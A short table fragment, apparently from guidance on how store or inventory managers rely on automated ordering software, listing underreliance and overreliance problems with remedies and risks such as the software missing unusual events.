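| The manager makes many changes because the figure "looks wrong" | Underreliance | Record the reasons and compare their costs | A short review undervalues warnings about rare events |
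| The manager has too many items to check and accepts every figure | Overreliance on some items | Automate steady items and have the manager check the rest | The software orders confidently without knowing about an unusual event |
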